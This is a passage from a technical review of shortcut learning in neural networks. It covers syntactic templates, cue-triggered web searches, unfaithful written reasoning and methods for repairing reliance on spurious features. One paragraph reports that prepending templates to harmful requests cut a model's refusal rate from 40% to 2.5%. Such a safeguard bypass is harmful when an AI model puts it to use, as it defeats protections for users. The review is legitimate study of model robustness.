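These results fit the earlier finding that networks learn a complex feature when a simple one leaves a substantial loss. Single phrases are a strong low-degree signal, but predicting from them alone gets more than a third of the labels wrong. The model may still rely on the most predictive phrases. Román Jaimes built pairs of examples around these phrases, with the same hypothesis but different premises and labels. The ordinary model classified both examples correctly in 63.5% of pairs, and further training on such pairs raised this to 81.0%. Some of the gain could come from practice with premises written by a language model.

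Success on partial inputs is even weaker evidence of a shortcut when models are more capable. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that models often answer multiple-choice questions from the choices alone, sometimes by inferring the question. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The BenchMarker toolkit therefore reports a shortcut only if models find the answer without the question and guess the question incorrectly.

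### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the grammatical pattern of a sentence, a cue found throughout ordinary text. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples that linked a subject to an object, such as Paris to France. Each kind of fact, such as which country a city is in or which genre a musician plays, had its own *syntactic template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the same facts in altered sentences and in templates from other kinds of fact.

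| Accuracy by model size | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Paraphrase with different syntax | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Template from another subject area | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Larger models handled paraphrases better, but not templates from another subject area. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a spurious correlation between syntax and subject. However, accuracy still collapsed with random words that kept the syntax, so the models cannot have relied on parts of speech alone. They may have recognised familiar words or phrases.

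Some reliance on the template was also reasonable. The researchers worded every template neutrally, saying only that the subject was associated with the object, to avoid other hints about the topic. The template was therefore the only part of the wording that indicated which kind of fact to supply, so the drop in accuracy does not measure how far reliance on the template exceeded its predictive value.

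The same study tested larger models without fine-tuning them. After the researchers replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short messages with 69% accuracy in "in-domain" templates and 36% in "cross-domain" ones. The researchers had sorted templates into these groups by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close copy, whatever the reason, so this selection could produce much of the gap. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what those models had trained on. They tested no reasoning models, and every model in the study is now more than a year old.

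They also added templates to 1,000 harmful requests. Placing a template from a data set without refusals before each request cut the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. This would make sense if the model had learned to refuse only in response to certain kinds of sentences. But the added text was an instruction to do something else, which may have distracted the model from the request. Mathematics templates in their original wording raised the refusal rate.

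### A cue that triggers a web search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, controlled the correlation more tightly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. One cue was an instruction to put the answer between "answer" tags. It accompanied the factual questions, for which searching is useful, but does not itself indicate whether a search is needed.

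The researchers then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the cue. They varied the correlation by changing the share of cued training examples that were paired with searching.

| Share of cued examples paired with search | Rise in search rate on DeepMath | Rise in search rate on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
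| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level problems. The cue had a clear effect at 80% and above, but little or none at 70% and below. Qiu and colleagues also found a threshold in small networks, but theirs concerned how long the core feature took to learn. Each row here comes from a single 30-step training run with one cue, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

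A counterexample such as a waterbird on land raises the loss of a classifier that relies on the background, but an unnecessary search doesn't reduce an agent's reward if the final answer is still correct. Another cue, a tag that resembled a web index entry, raised the model's search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points but lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the reward did little to discourage the habit. The "answer" tags did more damage, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%.

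Pairing code-like cues with the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable rise in Python use on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, since the model improved at factual questions during training but not at mathematics. A simpler explanation is that the cues never predicted Python use very well. Because the cues were paired with problems rather than tools, they could predict Python use only if the model regularly used Python on those problems.

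The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the code-like cues accompanied the factual questions instead, the search rate on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. This fits the availability explanation, because earlier training on text probably made a "web index" tag easier to associate with searching than a code header.

The researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. The effect of all three search-related cues fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on mathematics problems stayed about the same or improved. But a model that never searched could do equally well on those problems, so the accuracy results do not show that the model still searched when it needed to.

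### Skipping the written step

A model that writes out its reasoning can also ignore what it has written. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on chains such as

a × b − c → d − c → answer,

where d is the product of a and b, and all arithmetic is modulo 97 (only the remainder after division by 97 counts). A model can calculate the answer from the written step or directly from the original expression. To find out which it does, the researchers replace d with a random number and see whether the answer changes.

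In one experiment, they corrupted the original expression in 1% of training examples and the written step in 10%, so the original expression predicted the answer correctly about 99% of the time and the written step about 90%. The transformers first used the written step because it is simpler, leaving only one operation to perform, and later switched to the original expression because it is more predictive. A five-layer model switched sooner than a three-layer one. In a variant where the first step combined two operations, models kept using the written step at higher noise levels.

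Wang and colleagues then added a shortcut, using chains of the form (a ± b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38. When c was 0, 2 or 19, replacing d had less effect on the model's predictions than it did across the full test set, and the model more often reached the right answer after writing a wrong step. The researchers conclude that shortcuts encourage models to skip the reasoning.

The arithmetic alone could produce this pattern. The written step still contains c, so even a model that always calculates from that step will often give the same answer when d changes.

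| Value of c | Possible answers | Chance that a random d leaves the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 19 | 0 or 19 | 50% |
| 2 | Any even number | 5% |
| Average over all 38 values | | 8% |

If the three shortcut values are equally common, a model that never skips a step would keep its answer in about 52% of the shortcut examples, compared with 8% of all examples. A fair test would compare trained models' rates with these figures. The chains modulo 97 avoid this problem, because any change to d changes the correct result of d − c.

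### Deduction with weaker label correlations

Removing a shortcut from the data may not be enough for a model to learn the core rule. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. In *implicit* reasoning, the model answers without first writing the steps of a proof.

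Randomly generated problems contain shortcuts. For example, the more often the queried statement appears in a problem, the more likely it is to be provable, with a correlation of 0.43. Vompa and Tammet added modified problems that had nearly the same surface statistics as the originals but the opposite label. This reduced the correlation to 0.08, and the correlation between the label and the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02.

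They tested eight-layer models on problems from a different generator. The extra data raised the accuracy of implicit answers by about 7 points when the models also learned to write out proofs, but had no clear effect otherwise (−0.6 ± 7.8 points). These figures are for problems that need at most six rounds of deduction, the maximum in training. A plausible explanation is that, without the shortcut, the final label may provide too little low-degree signal for a model to learn a long deduction, whereas a written proof provides a target for every step. The proofs could also help simply by giving the model more to learn from.

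With both changes and a mask that let the model read the whole problem at once, increasing the depth from eight to 128 layers closed the gap between implicit answers and written reasoning on problems with up to six rounds of deduction. Written reasoning remained better on longer problems. The extra layers helped the models apply a compositional rule, which supports part of the composition argument. The result does not show that depth reduces reliance on a shortcut, because the researchers did not hold a shortcut fixed while adding layers. Vompa and Tammet also note that more complex spurious features may remain in the data.

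### Irrelevant conditions in mathematics problems

*SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with added conditions that did not affect the answer. The largest model's average accuracy fell from 75.4% to 66.4%, and an eight-billion-parameter model's fell from 60.0% to 46.1%.

For each model, the researchers collected up to 20 problems that it solved only without the added condition. They compared the model's internal activations on the two versions to find directions associated with the failures. They then edited the weights W of selected units to remove their output along such a direction d, which has length 1:

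W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. The edit leaves the rest of each unit's output unchanged and requires no further training. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by 11.8 points on the altered problems and by 2 points on the originals.

The researchers traced the failures to two patterns, working irrelevant conditions into the solution and repeatedly doubting sound steps. The first could be a shortcut learned from textbook-style problems, where almost every stated condition matters. But nobody varied how often irrelevant conditions appeared in training, so the experiments can't confirm this. The second suggests a more general weakness in long reasoning. Reducing that weakness could also help on problems without distractions, which would explain the small gain on the original problems.

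## What the explanations predict about repair and robustness

Each explanation of shortcut learning implies a repair. If the last layer underuses a core feature that the network has already learned, replacing that layer should help. If the training objective causes the problem, a different objective should help, and if gradient descent causes it, changing its settings should affect the problem. A successful repair only partly supports the explanation, because it could work for another reason.

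### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a simple repair in 2022. They train a network as usual, freeze every layer except the last, and fit a new last layer to data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. The new layer is linear, so it can only reweight the features that the frozen layers already compute.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, used this method as a baseline. On Waterbirds, they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on held-out images from the shifted distribution and got a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training gave 60.0% and minimizing the worst group's loss gave 84.6%. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the last hidden layer clearly contained most of the information needed to recognise the bird. This agrees with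 the earlier finding that most of the "forgetting" on Waterbirds happens in the last layer.

When Uselis and Oh retrained the last layer on the original training images instead, worst-group accuracy was only 79.4%. One reason is that the background still predicts the label in those images. The network may also have already fitted them. If it has memorized an image of a waterbird on land, its last hidden layer may represent that image as an obvious waterbird, even if the network would not recognize a similar bird in a new image. A new last layer then learns little from this counterexample.

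### Classifiers on earlier layers

If memorization affects the last hidden layer most, an earlier layer should be a better starting point for a new classifier. Uselis and Oh tested this by training a linear classifier on each layer of a frozen network. The table shows worst-group accuracy for classifiers trained only on the original training data. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several spurious features.

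| Layer used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 79.4% | 56.0% | 20.8% |
| Best earlier layer | 87.1% | 82.0% | 46.0% |

With plenty of shifted data, earlier layers had no advantage on Waterbirds, where the last two hidden layers scored 93.9% and 94.0%, but they were still about six points better on MultiCelebA. With at most 3% of the shifted data, earlier layers were better by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. Vision transformers gained less than convolutional networks and lost slightly in one test of noisy images.

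To look for a cause, Uselis and Oh measured how far new examples of a group lie from that group's training examples, relative to the distances among the training examples. For minority groups, this relative distance was much larger in the last hidden layer than in earlier layers. They suggest memorization as a likely reason.

However, they used shifted data to choose the best layer and the new classifier's settings, even when they trained that classifier only on the original data. Someone without shifted data could not make these choices the same way. The best layer varied between data sets, although the second-to-last hidden layer beat the last one on all three.

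### When the correlation is perfect

Retraining the last layer works only if the frozen layers represent the core feature and the retraining data include examples that break the correlation. If the spurious feature always matches the label in the original training set, that set has no such examples. A researcher could collect them elsewhere, but the network may never have learned the core feature.

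Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examined this case by training small fully connected networks on the images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. At first, the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. A linear classifier trained on the middle layers of five such networks told cars from trucks with only 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Yunis warns that even this figure is probably too high, because the classifier was almost as large as the original network. Retraining the last layer would therefore recover little of the core feature here.

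A pre-trained network could do much better, because it may recognise cars and trucks before it sees the correlated data. Yunis cites work by Izmailov and colleagues in which the success of last-layer retraining depended most on the architecture, settings and data used in pre-training. A good result therefore shows that a network represents the core feature, but not that it learned the feature from the correlated data.

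### Modelling the input instead of the label

Gradient starvation implies that the training objective is partly responsible for shortcut learning, because it lets learning stop once the model has found a shortcut. A model that has to account for the whole image must learn more than the background, which gives little information about the shape of a bird's beak.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested such models in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. An ordinary, or *discriminative*, classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. A *generative classifier* estimates p(x | y), the probability of the input given each label, and chooses the label with the largest p(x | y)·p(y). For images, Li and colleagues used a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to a test image, had the model predict that noise under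 each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model with the label as the first token and chose the label that made the text most probable.

Every model started from random weights, and its settings were tuned without shifted data. The comparison included three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts without using group labels. Two of them emphasize examples that are hard for an earlier or parallel model, and the third samples the classes equally. In the table, "shifted" accuracy is accuracy on the worst group, except for Camelyon17, where it is accuracy on images from a new hospital.

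| Data set | Ordinary, familiar data | Ordinary, shifted | Best of the three methods, shifted | Generative, familiar data | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
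| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on all five distribution shifts, though on CelebA they beat equal sampling of the classes by only half a point. On CivilComments, they lost almost 11 points on data like the training data.

Gradient measurements support the starvation account. During ordinary training on CivilComments, the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished, and the gradient from minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients stayed similar and rose slightly. To test whether learning to model text is enough by itself, Li and colleagues moved the label to the end of each comment, so that the same network first modelled the text and then predicted its label. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the text objective and 61.4% for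 the generative classifier. A network that learns more about its input can evidently still use a shortcut when it predicts the label.

Two results count against model size as an alternative explanation, although the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and the experiment that moved the label compared models of identical size and design. The image experiments are harder to interpret because the two kinds of classifier also had different architectures.

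### Why a generative model can still use the shortcut

By Bayes' rule, a perfect model of p(x | y) gives the same predictions as a perfect model of p(y | x). A perfect generative classifier would therefore use a spurious feature as much as the feature's predictive value warrants. Any difference between the two kinds of classifier must come from limited data or an imperfect model.

Li and colleagues studied this in a simple linear case. The core input is normally distributed around the label, +1 or −1, with standard deviation σ. The spurious input is binary and indicates the correct label 90% of the time. More than a thousand other inputs are noise. They compared logistic regression with a generative method, *linear discriminant analysis*, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with the same spread for both. At σ = 0.15, the generative method put almost no weight on the spurious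 input after only 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

The weights the model would learn from unlimited data explain the reversal. The table shows how much each input contributes to the score when the core input is at its average value.

| Spread of the core input | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Accuracy on the minority |
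|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.4 | Almost 100% |
| σ = 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 63% |

Given how well the spurious input predicts the class, it should contribute only ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The generative method gives it twice that, because it treats a two-valued input as if it were normally distributed. This does no harm when the core input varies little within each class, since the core contribution is then about 20 times as large. When the core input varies more, the same error makes the method misclassify many minority examples. With the correct weights, minority accuracy at σ = 0.6 would be 84%.

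Generative classifiers should therefore help most when the core feature is very consistent, as the type of bird is in Waterbirds. They also need a lot of computation, because every prediction requires a separate calculation for each label, and a diffusion model needs many passes for each calculation. Li and colleagues consider the amount of computation currently required impractical.

### Larger steps

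If shortcuts result partly from how gradient descent searches, its step size should affect them. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues varied this step size, called the *learning rate* (η in the gradient descent formula), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). In most experiments, they trained each network until it classified every training example correctly, then tested it on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on this data generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tested.

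| Task | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Dim digit beside a bright, spurious one | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph joined to a spurious digit | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Photograph joined to a spurious digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin, a pre-trained vision transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

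The effect was very large in some networks and absent in one, which was fully connected. But the learning rates for that network differed only by a factor of ten, compared with 250 for the ResNet-18 on the same task.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to confident mistakes. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature, and large steps quickly inflate its scores. They consider a network that gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong, and prove that if all its scores are multiplied by k, the minority's loss relative to the majority's grows in proportion to k·e^(αk), where α > 0 is the original margin on the majority. Large steps therefore act like an automatic reweighting of the data.

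The starvation calculation shows how this could change the learned feature. With two classes and a 2.5% minority, the majority and minority pushes on the spurious weight balance when the spurious score reaches ln(0.975/0.025) = 3.66. Small steps approach this level gradually. If a large step overshoots to a score of 6, minority examples supply about 91% of the total push, and the net effect is to reduce the spurious weight while still increasing the core feature's weight.

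In the experiments, the networks in which minority examples most dominated the batch loss at some point in training also did best on the unbiased test. This correlation fits the mechanism but does not prove it. The theorem assumes the inflated scores, and a companion result about gradients assumes that the part of the network that handles the core feature has already settled. Neither result explains how the network learns the core feature, and Barsbey and colleagues say they are far from a complete explanation.

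Barsbey and colleagues compared the losses of the two groups in two tasks. In both, the losses were less equal at large learning rates, although the difference was slight on coloured digits. This does not fit Puli and colleagues' earlier suggestion that large learning rates help by keeping margins more uniform.

Tuning other settings worked about as well. On coloured digits, the best ResNet-18 reached 92.2% accuracy with tuning of the learning rate, 91.2% with momentum, 90.3% with batch size and 89.7% with a penalty on squared weights. The penalty changes which solution has the lowest loss, so these results do not isolate the effect of the search process. They show that a method for reducing reliance on shortcuts should be compared with a well-tuned ordinary network, since tuning alone can change accuracy by tens of points.

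### Forcing a network to learn something else

If a simple feature prevents a network from learning a complex one, blocking the simple feature should let the network learn the other. Training several networks and combining them is not enough, because they may all rely on the same shortcut, as Shah and colleagues found.

Yunis trains networks one after another and prevents each from using the main directions found by its predecessors. After each round, the method decomposes every weight matrix W into directions ordered by strength and stores the three strongest input directions. The next network starts from new random weights. At each step, the method removes the stored directions from its gradient G:

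G ← G(I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of V are the stored directions and I is the identity matrix. It removes them from the weights in the same way.

On the joined digits and photographs, the first networks relied on the digit, so swapping it for the other class's digit made almost every answer wrong. In later rounds, swapping the photograph made more than 70% of answers wrong, which shows that the networks had begun to use the car or truck even though training included no information about which feature was spurious. A version that treated each weight matrix as one long vector failed, because in so many dimensions a network can easily find a new direction that represents the same feature.

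The method did not transfer well to larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten ResNet-18s on ImageNet and tested whether a linear classifier could use their combined features to sort images from another data set into its 100 categories.

| Networks | Accuracy on the new data set |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten trained independently | 29.8% |
| Ten with earlier directions blocked | 30.4% |
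| Ten with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7% |

Blocking directions gave almost no gain over independent training, probably because the networks relearned similar features in different directions. The penalty in the last row targets similarity more directly by discouraging networks from treating the same pairs of images as alike. It helped considerably with images, but not with small language models. Their representations looked different, but their predictions stayed similar, and penalizing similar predictions did not help either.

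The ImageNet test measures whether networks learn more features, not whether they rely less on a spurious one. None of these methods identifies which features are spurious. If the core feature were the easiest to learn, blocking it would push later networks towards the spurious one.

### The same information in another form

The availability explanation implies that presenting the same information differently should change which features a network uses. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compares infrared and colour images of the same prostate tissue. The infrared images were taken in ten bands, before the tissue was stained with the usual dyes and photographed in colour. They contain chemical information that the stain does not show, yet a ResNet-50 trained to detect tumours did worse with them than with the colour images.

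| Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 83.9% |
| Infrared | 76.4% |
| Infrared converted to synthetic stained images | 83.2% |

The infrared network relied mostly on the average spectrum. When Oh and colleagues averaged away all spatial detail and retrained the network, accuracy fell by less than half a point, compared with more than 20 points for stained images. The chemical spectrum is a useful cue, but it seems to have kept the network from learning the structure of the tissue. Oh and colleagues report that current robustness methods did not solve the problem.

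Converting the images removed most of the deficit, even though conversion cannot add information about a particular tissue sample. This supports the availability explanation. However, the conversion network was trained on pairs of infrared and stained images, so it added general information about which patterns matter in stained tissue. Accuracy also varied considerably between the patient groups used for testing.

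### Features unrelated to the label

All these repairs assume that the harmful feature predicts the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that a network can also fail because, along with the predictive features, it learns features that are uncorrelated with the label. They prove that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by SGD on inputs with a specified feature structure.

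A small calculation shows one way this can occur. Let s be a core feature equal to the label, +1 or −1, and let z be a property of the background that averages 0.5 in both classes. In a linear model, the initial push on the weight for z is proportional to the average of label times z, which is zero. But a ReLU unit learns only from inputs that switch it on. If a unit responds only to the positive class, the corresponding average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it gains a weight on z. A unit for the negative class does the same. The result could be a network that computes

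max(0, s + z) − max(0, −s + z).

The network always answers correctly when z is between 0 and 1. If z falls to −1 in new data, both units switch off and the score is zero for every input. A network without the weights on z would compute s and be unaffected. Balancing the groups would not prevent this failure, because z is already balanced.

The experimental evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a student network to directly reproduce a teacher network's internal representations. Those representations generalized to shifted data, but the student did not, so good targets for the hidden layers are not enough to ensure generalization. Contamination would explain this failure, but so might an ordinary shortcut, since the student could have predicted the teacher's representations from properties that accompanied them only in the training data.

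The same ambiguity affects the experiment with tinted photographs of cats and dogs. Nagarajan and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy on all-green test images to a hidden correlation in the colour channels, but feature contamination could also explain it.

### Why shifted test data may not reveal reliance

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on shifted data too. Li and colleagues plot both accuracies for many classifiers and look for *effective robustness*, which means higher accuracy on shifted data than the trend among ordinary classifiers predicts.

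The generative classifiers were clearly above the trend on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW they followed the same trend as ordinary classifiers. The 47-point gain on Waterbirds could therefore come largely from recognising birds better in general, which raises accuracy on every group, rather than from relying less on the background.

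A rising trend can also occur when models rely heavily on shortcuts. In the two-cue example from the start, suppose the spurious cue is still right 93% of the time in the new data. A model that follows it then scores 95% on the old data and 93% on the new, while a model that follows the core cue scores 90% on both. The two accuracies rise together, and the model that relies on the shortcut ranks first. The ranking reverses only when the spurious cue's accuracy on the new data falls below 90%.

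Relying on a spurious correlation can raise a model's score on a benchmark with a mild distribution shift, even if the benchmark is meant to detect that reliance. To measure reliance, a benchmark must weaken or reverse the correlation enough that the shortcut performs worse than the core rule. Experiments that change one feature at a time measure reliance more clearly than worst-group accuracy, which also depends on how well the model extracts the core feature.

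### Predictions and results

| Explanation | Prediction | Result | Remaining alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network represents the core feature, but its last layer underuses it | A new last layer trained on balanced data helps | 93.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Pre-training may have supplied the core feature |
| Late layers memorize counterexamples | Earlier layers are more useful when only the original data are available | Gains of 8 to 26 points on three data sets | Shifted data guided the choice of layer |
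| Predicting only the label lets learning stop at a shortcut | Generative classifiers rely less on it | Better on all five shifts, but clearly above the trend on two | Better overall recognition, or a different architecture |
| Gradient descent settles on the shortcut | Larger steps help | Differences of up to 54 points, and almost none in one network | Penalties on weights and other settings give similar gains |
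| Simple features block complex ones | Blocking the simple ones brings out the others | Success on joined images, little gain in larger networks | Features can return in another form |
| Availability determines which feature wins | Converting the input changes what the network learns | Infrared accuracy rises from 76.4% to 83.2% | The conversion brings in knowledge from stained images |
| Networks also learn features unrelated to the label | Removing spurious correlations is not enough | A theorem for one hidden layer, and a student that fails despite a robust teacher | The student may have used an ordinary shortcut |
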